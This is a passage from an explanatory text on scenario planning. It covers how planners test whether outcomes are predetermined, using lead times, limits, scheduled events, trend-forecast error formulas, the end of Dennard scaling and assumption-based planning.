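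The claim that at least 12 will open is much weaker, because projects often run late. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that of more than 16,000 projects around the world, 47.9% met their budgets, but only 8.5% met both budget and schedule. More than four in five of the projects that met their budgets therefore finished late. These figures do not show how late, so a planner cannot use them to determine whether a power station due in three years will open within five.

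Planners can allow for delay by choosing a lower threshold. Suppose ten plants are under construction and each has an 80% chance of opening by the planning date. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten open is about 11%, while the chance that at least seven do is about 88%. As with Shell's oil provinces, a shared cause makes this calculation wrong. If all ten plants are waiting for the same turbine maker, they may all be late.

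The ceiling can also fail. A government can shorten its approval process, though Selin points out that speeding things up usually has a cost. Owners can reopen closed plants, which planners will miss if they count only new construction. Planners also have to check how far a project has progressed. Once builders have spent most of the money, finishing is usually cheaper than stopping, but a project that has only been announced is easy to cancel.

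### Limits, and trends that run into them

Some quantities cannot rise above a certain level by a certain date because there is not enough material, space or money. Selin gives the example of a grocery chain whose growth depends on refrigerated transport, ports and crop yields, however many customers want its products. Like a lead time, such a limit sets a maximum but does not determine whether the quantity will reach it.

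Planners can recognise a real limit by asking what would have to change to raise it, and how long that would take. Many supposed limits hold only at today's prices and with today's methods. Oil reserves, for example, can grow when higher prices pay for more exploration.

Some trends cannot continue because they will reach a limit. A port that handles 60 million tonnes of cargo a year and can handle at most 100 million would be full in about seven and a half years if traffic grew by 7% a year. Within eight years, traffic would have to grow more slowly, ships would have to go elsewhere or the port would have to expand. Planners would know that one of these will happen, but not which. If an expansion takes ten years and nobody has begun one, they can rule out expansion.

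In an article for McKinsey, Roxburgh suggests projecting a trend at least 25 years ahead and asking whether the result is credible. Japan's oil demand was growing by about 20% a year in the early 1970s. At that rate, it would have multiplied by about 95 in 25 years, so the growth had to end. But the test does not show when, and a planner in 1972 needed to know whether it would end before 1975. Roxburgh makes the same point about financial services, which cannot grow forever as a share of the economy, although nobody knew at what share they would stop. He recommends including at least one scenario in which the growth stops sooner rather than later.

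Forecasters can also easily put the limit in the wrong place. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility has fallen by an average of about 0.062 births per woman each year in the countries they studied. At that pace, a world average of 2.2 would reach zero in about 35 years, so the decline must slow down. But researchers used to think that extremely low fertility was mainly a problem of rich countries. A forecast that fertility could not fall much further would have been a poor one for Thailand, where the rate was 0.87 in 2025, and for Colombia, where it was 1.01.

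Roxburgh treats economic reactions as another kind of limit. If demand rises sharply, prices rise, which discourages buyers and encourages suppliers until demand or prices come down. This is a good reason to doubt that any price will rise for ever, but it doesn't show how far a price will fall. When oil was at $120 a barrel, Roxburgh and his colleagues presented a scenario with oil at $70 and dismissed a question about $10 as unnecessarily radical. The price soon fell below $50. High prices were only part of the cause, because the fall came during a world financial crisis.

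### Scheduled events

Contracts and laws often fix the date of an event years in advance. McKinsey advises planners to look for such events 24 to 60 months ahead, because most companies' planning exercises stop at 12 to 18 months.

Roxburgh's example is the American adjustable-rate mortgage. In 2005 and 2006, lenders sold record numbers of these loans with low introductory rates that lasted three years. A wave of borrowers was therefore due to move to new rates in 2008 and 2009. Anyone who knew the sales figures could have worked this out in 2006. Roxburgh concludes that "something bad was going to happen to the economy in 2008."

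The contracts fixed the reset dates, but not how many borrowers would reach them or what they would then pay. A borrower who had sold the house, refinanced the loan or stopped paying never reached the reset, and the new payment depended on interest rates at the time. Whether people could refinance depended on house prices. Planners could have made a claim about the number of loans with a reset date in 2008, but claims about defaults and bank losses needed separate mechanisms. Roxburgh says that planners who knew about the resets could not have known when the market would notice them. He was also writing after the crash, when it was easy to see which schedule mattered.

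A date set by law is less firmly fixed than one set by contract if the body that set it can move it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

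A company that had treated August 2026 as predetermined would have prepared 16 months too early. The date was conditional on the EU's legislators leaving it alone, and a planner could have followed the amendment as it went through. The new dates are conditional in the same way. Planners judging a scheduled event should ask who can change its date, how quickly, and whether they have a reason to.

### Actors with few options

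Sometimes an outcome seems fixed because the people who control it have only one sensible choice. Shell's planners thought this was true of the oil producers. To make this case, planners list everything those people could do and show that all but one choice would leave them clearly worse off.

The argument fails if planners leave out an option or underrate one, as Shell's planners did with investing surplus oil revenue abroad. It also fails if they misjudge what the actor wants, or if someone else takes over. A government can do what its predecessor thought impossible, sometimes because it cares less about the consequences. Claims about what an actor will not do are usually the safest. For example, planners can more easily show that a state with no spare oil will not double its exports next year than predict what it will do instead.

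### Certainties that institutions hold up

Selin extends this reasoning to certainties that last only because people keep them in place. Governments and companies protect the policies and markets they profit from. Experts agree on a way of measuring something and stop looking for others, and customs make some choices seem natural. She writes that what looks inevitable is often "actively upheld by vested interests". Planners can recognise such a certainty by asking who would lose if it changed and how much power they have.

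These belong under the conditional label, and the condition is that the institution survives. Selin observes that policies and governance structures recently thought untouchable have been improvised or openly challenged. She contrasts regulatory rhythms, which a new regime may overthrow, with demographic transitions, which it cannot. The distinction is useful, although a government can change population size by opening or closing its borders.

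An institution's members can often change its rules, whereas nobody in Benares can stop rain that has already fallen. In nuclear energy, Selin would keep the industry's commitment to safety, which supports public trust, but question rigid licensing rules that slow innovation. An organisation with influence could campaign against such a rule, not just treat it as a fixed feature of every scenario.

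Selin also suggests finding certainties by reading a finished set of scenarios and noting what stays the same in all of them. This is a good way to find unstated assumptions, but it is poor evidence that they are true, since an element may stay the same only because no one thought to vary it. For example, every scenario in Shell's book of January 1973 had oil at $6.15 a barrel or less.

### How the structure of a system creates predetermined elements

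Burt and Wright trace predetermined elements to the structure of a system, and would have planners study how factors and actors affect one another instead of checking for one mechanism at a time.

Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, explain the idea with three layers. People notice events first. Below them are trends, which give some warning but may break. The deepest layer is the structure that produces both. In Shell's oil market, Libya's 1970 production cuts were an event, the rising demand for imports was a trend, and the structure was the mismatch between what consumers needed and what producers had reason to pump.

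Structure often takes the form of feedback, in which an effect acts on its own cause. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when interest adds to savings and the larger sum earns more interest. A balancing loop works against the change, as when larger savings encourage spending that reduces them. If the balancing effect is delayed, the quantity may overshoot and then swing back. Roxburgh's economic reactions are balancing loops, and the years needed to develop an oilfield are one reason oil prices swing so widely.

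This approach can show why facts that look separate have the same cause. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, reports that people building scenarios had seen the important past events but understood their significance only when they discussed them together. Most Western governments had similarly missed the meaning of the Libyan cuts.

A structure is predetermined only if it lasts. Hodgson and Sharpe illustrate their method with a British government study of transport over the next 50 years, drawing a different pair of loops for each of its four scenarios. In one, dependable travel services push the volume of transport up while the stress of a relentless system holds it back. Transport grows in two scenarios and shrinks in the other two. Hodgson and Sharpe use structure to tell scenarios apart, while Burt and Wright use it to find what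 scenarios have in common. Planners can do both, but a loop that appears in only one scenario is part of the uncertainty. In the transport study, the better candidates for predetermined elements would be things that are present in all four scenarios from the start and cannot be replaced quickly, such as the existing roads, railways and towns.

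## Working out how far ahead a trend can be trusted

For many driving forces, planners have trend data but no mechanism that explains the trend. If the figures have moved in the same direction for twenty years, planners want to know whether they can assume in every scenario that the trend will continue for another ten.

A long, smooth trend shows that its causes have acted steadily so far, but not what they are or how long they will last. Different causes can produce the same line. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared two forecasting rules on 51 products and technologies. In the first, often called Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while in the second, Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The two rules did about equally well because total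 production of most products had grown at a steady rate.

The time trend and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose a cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and production has doubled every two years, so the cost has fallen smoothly by about 11% a year. If doubling then starts to take six years, the time trend still predicts that in ten years the cost will be 33% of its present level, but Wright's law predicts 69%. Planners who trust Wright's law can treat the lower cost as a conditional element and watch production. They also need a reason to think that production lowers cost, because Lafond and colleagues did not test whether lower costs had raised production instead.

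### A range that widens with time

Planners who have only the trend can still estimate how far off its forecasts are likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) give a formula for this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Using the logarithm turns a fixed percentage fall in cost into a fixed step down.

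In a random walk, each year's cost starts from where the last year's ended, so shocks accumulate. Drawing a straight line through the data instead means assuming that the cost will return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that average from the latest cost. Two things can go wrong:

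- **New shocks accumulate.** If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *s* (a measure of their typical size), *t* independent shocks add *s*²*t* to the variance of the forecast error, which is its standard deviation squared.
- **The estimated drift is wrong.** An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *s*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after *t* years it adds *s*²*t*²/*m*.

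Together these give

variance of the forecast error = *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and the planner has 10 yearly changes. Two years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (2 + 0.4) = 0.096, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.31. The model works in logarithms, so the planner raises *e* to the power 0.31 to get a factor of about 1.4. The cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between the forecast divided by 1.4 and the forecast multiplied by 1.4. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8 and the factor is about 2.4.

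At first, accumulated shocks cause most of the forecast error. Error in the estimated drift becomes equally large when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, and is larger beyond that point.

### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester, milk and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They then made forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the six most recent years of costs at each date. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

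The errors grew with time in about the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allowed. The reason, they argue, is that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. They therefore let each year's change include a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock, which changes the variance to

*s*² × [(1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²)(*t* + *t*²/*m*) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

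When θ is zero, this is the original formula. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well. The table applies both versions to the example above.

| Years ahead | One standard deviation, independent shocks | One standard deviation, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.23 | a factor of 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 4.71 | 7.98 |

The correction makes almost no difference after one year but a large one after ten. Planners also have to estimate *s* from the same short record, which makes large errors more common than a normal distribution implies. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's *t* distribution. With 10 yearly changes, a 95% range extends 2.26 standard deviations each way, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution.

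The test was demanding because six years of costs are very little to base a 20-year forecast on. Errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had records that long. But they chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, while the technologies' own records suggested an average of about 0.25. They also used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster in the past could not have known that nuclear electricity, one of the 13 they dropped, would keep getting more expensive. The results therefore apply to trends that mostly lasted.

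Some of the 53 trends broke, and the test includes the resulting errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They report that expert opinion, the alternative, has problems too, with forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Faster trends also tended to be noisier. Milk became about 2% cheaper a year, with an *s* of 0.02. For DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year on average, *s* was 0.83. In Farmer and Lafond's linear fit, an *s* of 0.2 corresponds to a cost that falls about 21% a year. A planner with a rapid trend should expect a wide range of outcomes, even if the trend looks straight on a chart.

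### From the range to a number of years

How much error the planner can accept depends on the decision. Suppose an appliance maker is designing a product around a component whose cost behaves as in the example. The product will make money unless the component costs more than twice the forecast, and the company will accept a one-in-twenty chance of that.

With the correction and Student's *t*, the chance is just under one in twenty after two years and about one in ten after three. The company can therefore treat the cost trend as predetermined for two years. If the product could survive a component at four times the forecast cost, the company could treat the trend as predetermined for five years. The right level of risk depends on how much the company would lose from each kind of mistake.

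How much a forecast can be trusted depends as much on what it claims as on how far ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year, with an *s* of 0.15. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Under the same model, the chance that the price would be at least 80% lower is only slightly better than even. Every scenario could therefore include a lower price in 2030, but an 80% fall is too uncertain to include in all of them.

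A forecast of a trend's direction can become more reliable over longer periods. On these figures, the chance that modules would be cheaper was only about three in four after one year, because random price changes in a single year could outweigh the downward drift. After 17 years the chance was 95%. This holds only if the drift lasts, as the model assumes.

### The oil-demand forecast of 1978

According to Wack, the oil industry grew more steadily than any other major industry before 1973. He reproduces a large oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. The company gave a range, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Wack does not name the company, but says that it put more resources than most into studying the future and that people respected its work.

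A formula based on past noise would not have helped a forecaster who relied on the calm years, because steady growth makes the range narrow whether or not the growth is about to end. For example, if demand had grown steadily for 20 years with an *s* of 0.02, one standard deviation six years ahead would be only about 8%, even with the correction. Farmer and Lafond also developed their method for costs, and they suspect that production is more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth.

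Wack gives similar evidence about the US economy. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied the records of the best-known forecasters from 1970 onward. The forecasters did quite well for more than half of the period but made four large errors, all when a recession, a recovery or a change in inflation was under way. A range based on their errors in ordinary years would have been too narrow to cover those four.

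The old growth in oil demand had depended partly on cheap oil, and a planner in 1978 could have seen that the price had since risen fourfold. In 1973 Shell's planners had told the company's refining and marketing managers, "You are about to become a low-growth industry." Oil use had always grown faster than the economy, but the planners now expected it to grow more slowly than the economy in industrial countries.

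The planners had also judged that no alternative fuel could be ready before the 1980s, even with a wartime crash programme. That lead time partly protected oil demand in the 1970s, but a forecast for 1984 went beyond it. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict the 1979 revolution in Iran, which pushed prices up again, or the depth of the 1982 recession. But a planner could have seen that demand was more likely to fall short of the old trend than to exceed it. Wack picked this forecast to show how badly forecasting can fail, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

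### Chip clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second, and a faster clock usually makes software run faster. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) reported that the clock speed of Intel's leading chips had increased fiftyfold in a decade. Gelsinger, who ran chip architecture at Intel, predicted that a processor in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (billion cycles per second).

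Unlike the oil forecasters, the chip makers had a known mechanism. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how engineers could shrink a transistor, the tiny switch from which they build chips. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, gives the arithmetic for one generation of chips, in which engineers reduce every dimension and the supply voltage by 30%:

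- The transistor switches in 30% less time, so the clock can run about 43% faster.
- Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Capacitance also falls by 30%, so power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half.
- The area becomes 0.7 × 0.7, which is also about half.

If a transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it let them raise clock speeds without making chips hotter. But it worked only if the voltage kept falling as fast as the dimensions did.

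*Trends in Processor Architecture* puts the actual fall in voltage at about 15% per generation, where the theory needed 30%. At that rate, power drops only to about 72% of its previous level while the area still halves, so heat per square centimetre rises by almost half. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names two obstacles. Engineers found it hard to take the voltage below about 1 volt, and an insulating layer inside the transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. A lower voltage also requires transistors that switch on more easily, and these leak more when off.

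Writers date the end of Dennard scaling to different years. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts it around 2004, *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) around 2006, and The Shape of Code in 2007. Intel cancelled two processors in 2004, and clock speeds levelled off near 4 GHz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power consumption as the main reason.

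Clock speeds and transistor counts rose together for decades, but transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds levelled off. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a later Intel chip that reached 4.4 GHz. The later chip's clock was only marginally faster, but it had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million. The two trends separated because only clock speed depended on the voltage.

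Gelsinger's range of 20 to 30 GHz was much too narrow for a forecast nine years ahead, since the top was only 1.5 times the bottom. If clock speeds had been as noisy as the cost in the worked example, one standard deviation at nine years would have been a factor of about three. A result of 4 GHz would then have been about 1.5 standard deviations below a forecast of 20 GHz, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

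### What chip planners knew by 2001

Anyone who extended the power trend along with the clock trend could have seen that heat would become a problem. Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research, calculated that a leading chip's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010 if the trends continued, and to about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. Some chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Gelsinger warned that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if designs did not change.

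By 2001 a planner could treat it as predetermined that clock speed, chip size and power would not all keep growing as they had. It was still uncertain which would slow. Borkar wanted to limit chip size and keep lowering the voltage. Gelsinger suggested putting several processors on one chip, as manufacturers later did, but he still expected clock speeds to reach 20 GHz or more.

He had reasons to expect a way round the limit. Clock speeds had flattened in the mid-1980s and picked up again when the industry changed to a different type of transistor. In 1989 Intel had extended 20 years of trends to predict a chip of over 250 megahertz for 2000, which by Gelsinger's account was far too low. A planner who had seen one limit overcome and one forecast prove too cautious could easily have trusted the trend too much the next time.

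A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, makes the same distinction. It says that people in the industry knew the limits long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way round them. It also says that the 1974 paper mentions the leakage problem, whereas Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* claims that the paper ignored it. Either way, Borkar had published a detailed account of the problem by 1999.

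Planners can set two dates for any trend, including trends in AI computing power and capability. The first is the year the error range becomes too wide for the decision. The second is the year something that grows with the trend, such as power use or cost, would exceed what anyone could supply or pay for. The trend counts as predetermined only until the earlier date.

For clock speeds, Borkar thought 100 to 200 watts was a realistic power target for a chip. He projected that power would double about every two and a half years, so a leading chip would pass 200 watts around 2002. Power actually grew more slowly, and the 2004 Pentium 4 was rated at 115 watts. The 2002 date was therefore a few years too early, but it was much closer to the real turning point in clock speeds than a forecast of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

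## Testing whether a predetermined element could fail to happen

Borkar found the weak point in the clock-speed trend by working out what would stop it. Planners can do the same for any claim they want to call predetermined, even one with a good mechanism behind it. Shell's planners did this in 1973 when they looked for developments that could delay the oil disruption. A general version has four steps:

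1. List every development that would stop the outcome or delay it past the date in the claim.
2. Judge whether each one could happen in time, and write down the evidence.
3. Try to describe a coherent world in which the outcome does not occur.
4. Reclassify the claim if necessary.

If none of the listed developments could happen before the date, the claim stays predetermined. If one or two could, and somebody can check for them, the claim becomes conditional on them not happening. If too many could happen to write as a condition, or one of them is quite likely, the outcome is uncertain.

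The second step takes most of the work. Wack thought that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. Planners should therefore spend their time checking facts, such as how long a pipeline takes to build and who has the authority to cancel it.

### A fuller list for the oil shock

Wack named only two developments that could delay the disruption, a huge oil discovery and the seizure of the producers, and did not explain why the planners ruled them out. The rest of his article adds to this list, because the planners had considered other ways the disruption might be avoided in their earlier studies and in the B scenarios. The last entry in the table is not in his article.

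| Development | Evidence available in 1973 | Could it have prevented a disruption in the 1970s? |
|---|---|---|
| Huge discoveries outside the Middle East | A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service | Not before about 1978, even if explorers had found the oil at once |
| Consuming countries seize the producers | Wack gave none | Doubtful, since a war would itself have disrupted supply |
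| A long world depression | Economies were booming | Yes, but governments would have tried to end it |
| Alternative fuels | None could be ready before the 1980s | No |
| Consumers cut back in advance | Governments seemed likely to react only afterwards | Yes, if they had acted |
| Producers choose to sell more | Yamani preferred to leave oil in the ground, but Saudi output was rising | Perhaps for a few years |
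| The price rises gradually | The Tehran agreement ran until 1975 | It might have made the change less sudden |

A higher price usually ends a shortage by attracting more supply. Shell's planners expected higher oil prices to reduce supply instead, at least for some years, because exporters that already earned more than they could spend would want to sell less. They also studied how easily buyers could switch fuels. Power stations and large factories could use coal or nuclear energy, but the producers considered these low-value markets and welcomed the change. Replacing oil in heating would require turning coal into gas or electricity, which was expensive, and replacing it in transport would cost even more. The planners therefore had good reasons to doubt that higher prices would quickly end a shortage.

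They had weaker reasons for dismissing combinations of smaller changes. Between January 1970 and September 1973, Saudi output rose by 5.1 million barrels a day, or about 1.4 million a year. If a mild recession had held annual import growth to 2 million barrels a day, as in earlier years, Saudi Arabia could have supplied about 70% of the increase by continuing to expand at the same rate. Neither development would have been a miracle, and together they might have delayed the shortage by several years.

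Falling pressure in the Saudi fields made this expansion doubtful, and with so little spare capacity, an accident could still have caused a shortage. The fuller list is therefore much stronger evidence for a disruption sometime in the 1970s than for one by 1975, so Shell's planners were right to leave the date open.

### Adding up small chances

Developments that look negligible one at a time can matter together. Suppose planners find eight developments that would each prevent an outcome, and give each a 3% chance. If the eight are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

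1 − 0.97⁸ = 0.22, or 22%.

To keep the total below 5%, each entry on the list would need a chance of about 0.6% or less. Few planners can tell a 3% chance from a 0.6% chance, so a claim is much safer if lead times rule out most entries than if the planners think each one unlikely. As with Shell's oil provinces, a shared cause would change the total, here by lowering it.

### Running the test on open questions

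Planners can also test the outcomes of a supposed uncertainty by listing what each would require. Shell's three-miracles scenario failed because it needed several unlikely things to happen at once.

Suppose planners in a country with no nuclear plants treat it as uncertain whether nuclear power will supply a third of the country's electricity in ten years. Parliament would have to lift a ban, the regulator would have to approve a design within three years, and builders would have to finish four plants in the remaining time. If the planners estimate the chances of these steps at 50%, 40% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps succeed, the combined chance is 4%. They can then treat it as nearly predetermined that nuclear power will supply less than a third. It is still uncertain whether nuclear power will supply any electricity, since that would take only one plant.

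In the view of Stanley Weeks, a writer on security, the test more often moves items from predetermined to uncertain. In *Change and Its Reflection in National Security Strategy and Force Structure*, he advises planners to look for critical uncertainties by questioning what they first took to be predetermined. He also warns that people who use Schwartz's approach spend too much time deciding on labels, because the same factor can often fit either list, depending on the planner's assumptions.

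Weeks's own lists for the Asia-Pacific region illustrate the problem. He lists continued US engagement as a possible predetermined element and an increased or decreased US military presence as a possible uncertainty. Both can be right if "engagement" means only that the United States will keep some treaties and trade in the region. If it means keeping at least the present number of troops, a president, Congress or a host government could end it, so planners should not call it predetermined. Writing the claim precisely removes most of the ambiguity that bothers Weeks.

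### Describing a world in which the outcome fails

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, RAND researchers Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a systematic way to do this, developed for the US Army. Their method starts with an existing plan and identifies the assumptions behind it. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it were false. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning horizon. An important assumption that is not vulnerable is close to what Wack meant by a predetermined element.

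For many years the Army assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways this could have ended:

- The threat could have disappeared.
- An enemy could have overrun Europe.
- The Europeans could have asked the Army to leave.
- American public opinion could have forced the president to withdraw the troops.
- The United States could have disbanded its army.

The threat's disappearance would not have seemed the most plausible of these, but it is the one that happened. Dewar and colleagues use this example to warn planners against shortening their lists too early. A planner can safely cross off a development that could not happen in time to affect the plan, but should keep one that merely seems unlikely.

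The researchers had already found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and 8 unstated, in a draft of the Army's future fighting doctrine. To look for vulnerable assumptions, they then asked a group of experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions to work out the Army's new role. In a second round, the experts saw everyone's questions and revised their own. In a third, they ranked the questions and explained how each one affected the Army.

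Anyone who would need to ask whether the United States still acts as the world's policeman accepts that it might not. The researchers matched the questions with the assumptions, chose four pairs, and used each as the basis for a world in which the assumption had failed. Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished, all of them at RAND, so their questions probably missed changes that outsiders would have considered.

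To describe a world in which a predetermined element fails to happen, planners have to explain how that world could develop from the present one. If the story requires a series of improbable events, they have more reason to trust that the element is predetermined. If it reads like ordinary history, they should reclassify the element. But they should not judge how likely a world is by how convincing its story sounds. Adding details can't make a story more likely, yet people often think a detailed story is more likely than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

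### Finding what the list leaves out

Nobody can list every way an outcome might fail to happen. Dewar admits this in his book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), and recommends showing the list to outsiders with a note that it contains everything the planners could think of. A fresh reader may then add something obvious that the planners missed. He reports that people find some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

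Planners most easily miss assumptions that everyone around them shares. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was surprised, but agreed they should consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering it. Dewar uses this story to support his own method, and concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

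Two planners can estimate how many developments they have missed by making separate lists and comparing them. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose one planner lists eight developments, the other lists six, and four appear on both lists. The first planner has found four of the second's six, or two-thirds. If her eight are also two-thirds of all the developments, there are about 12 in total. The two planners have found ten between them, so about two are still missing. For planners, the estimate is usually too low because colleagues tend to think of the same things. The second list should therefore come from someone with a different background.

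A plan can also create new ways to fail. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by modernising its factories in a novel way. It now depends on the suppliers of the new equipment, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which was on its original list of threats.

### Checking the planner's own confidence

The test depends on someone's judgement that a development is too unlikely to matter. Planners can easily check that judgement by asking several well-informed people separately whether the outcome is certain. If one disagrees, the planners can ask which development that person expects to prevent it. They should remove the claim from the predetermined list unless they can show that this development could not happen in time.

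A stricter rule that treats any disputed element as uncertain would have kept Shell's planners from calling the oil disruption predetermined, because the economist Morris Adelman and others expected prices to fall. The planners would have done better to ask these critics why they expected the producers to keep selling.

Agreement is even weaker evidence than disagreement. Wack reprinted a summary of the forecasts for the decade ahead that a panel of executives gave the *Harvard Business Review* in early 1971. They expected inflation to average nearly 4.5% a year and thought a downturn worse than the one in 1960–61 was unlikely, because the economy seemed to have become more "recession-proof". A severe recession began within three years.

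People are also much too confident when they are nearly sure. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed about 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made more than 60,000 assessments of current and future states of the world, such as the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), when officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time. Men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans were all overconfident.

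Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, adds that the officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted false statements. The equivalent mistake for scenario planners is to put too many elements on the predetermined list. But the officials made about 32 assessments each on average, while a planning team may study one claim for months. Friedman's figures show how misleading a first impression of near-certainty can be, and a team that has worked through the mechanism and the list of failures might do better.

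Mistakes on the predetermined list matter more because every scenario includes every item on it. Suppose a team lists ten independent elements and each really has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is only about 35%, so all the scenarios will probably contain at least one error. If each element has a 60% chance, the chance that all ten hold falls to about 0.6%. For a 95% chance that the whole list is right, each element needs about a 99.5% chance of holding.

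Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements. There is less evidence that scenario exercises do the same. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* (1995), Paul Schoemaker cites a 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, and says that people who give reasons often judge probabilities more accurately. But in his own research, asking people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed the ranges they considered possible, because they did not believe the reasons they had come up with.

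The third step of the test could backfire in the same way, because planners who invent an absurd world in which the outcome fails may become more confident that it will happen. They can reduce this risk by starting with the most ordinary way the outcome could fail, such as a two-year delay, and by asking someone who doubts the claim to write the account. Burt noted in 2010 that there had been little empirical research on Wack's contribution, so planners have to judge the exercise mostly by its reasoning.

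### Turning the list into dates for review

Once planners know what could make an element fail, they can watch for it. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. They want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. Technology often provides good ones, because an enemy usually has to demonstrate a new weapon before using it widely. Political signposts are less clear. The researchers decided that even seven UN interventions in a row would not settle whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman.

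They take a better political example from Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, off Norway. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, partly because European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West and the limit disappeared.

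The planners then looked for people who might lead such a change and identified Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist, Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell acted before this signpost appeared because the scenario was plausible enough to justify an extra effort to cut the platform's cost. Schwartz ran Shell's scenario team, so this success story has the same weakness as Wack's account of 1973.

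To decide when to act, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be and how long a response would take. Suppose a port assumes that no rival will open nearby. A rival could open in 2034 at the earliest, and the port would need five years to adapt its docks for other cargo, so it would have to decide by 2029. If the only signpost is the start of construction, three years before opening, the warning would not come until 2031.

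If the rival also has to apply for a permit seven years before opening, the port can wait and check once a year for an application. An earlier signpost gives the port more time but is less reliable, because many applications never lead to an opening. Without a signpost, the port can wait only if it could respond quickly enough after the rival opened.

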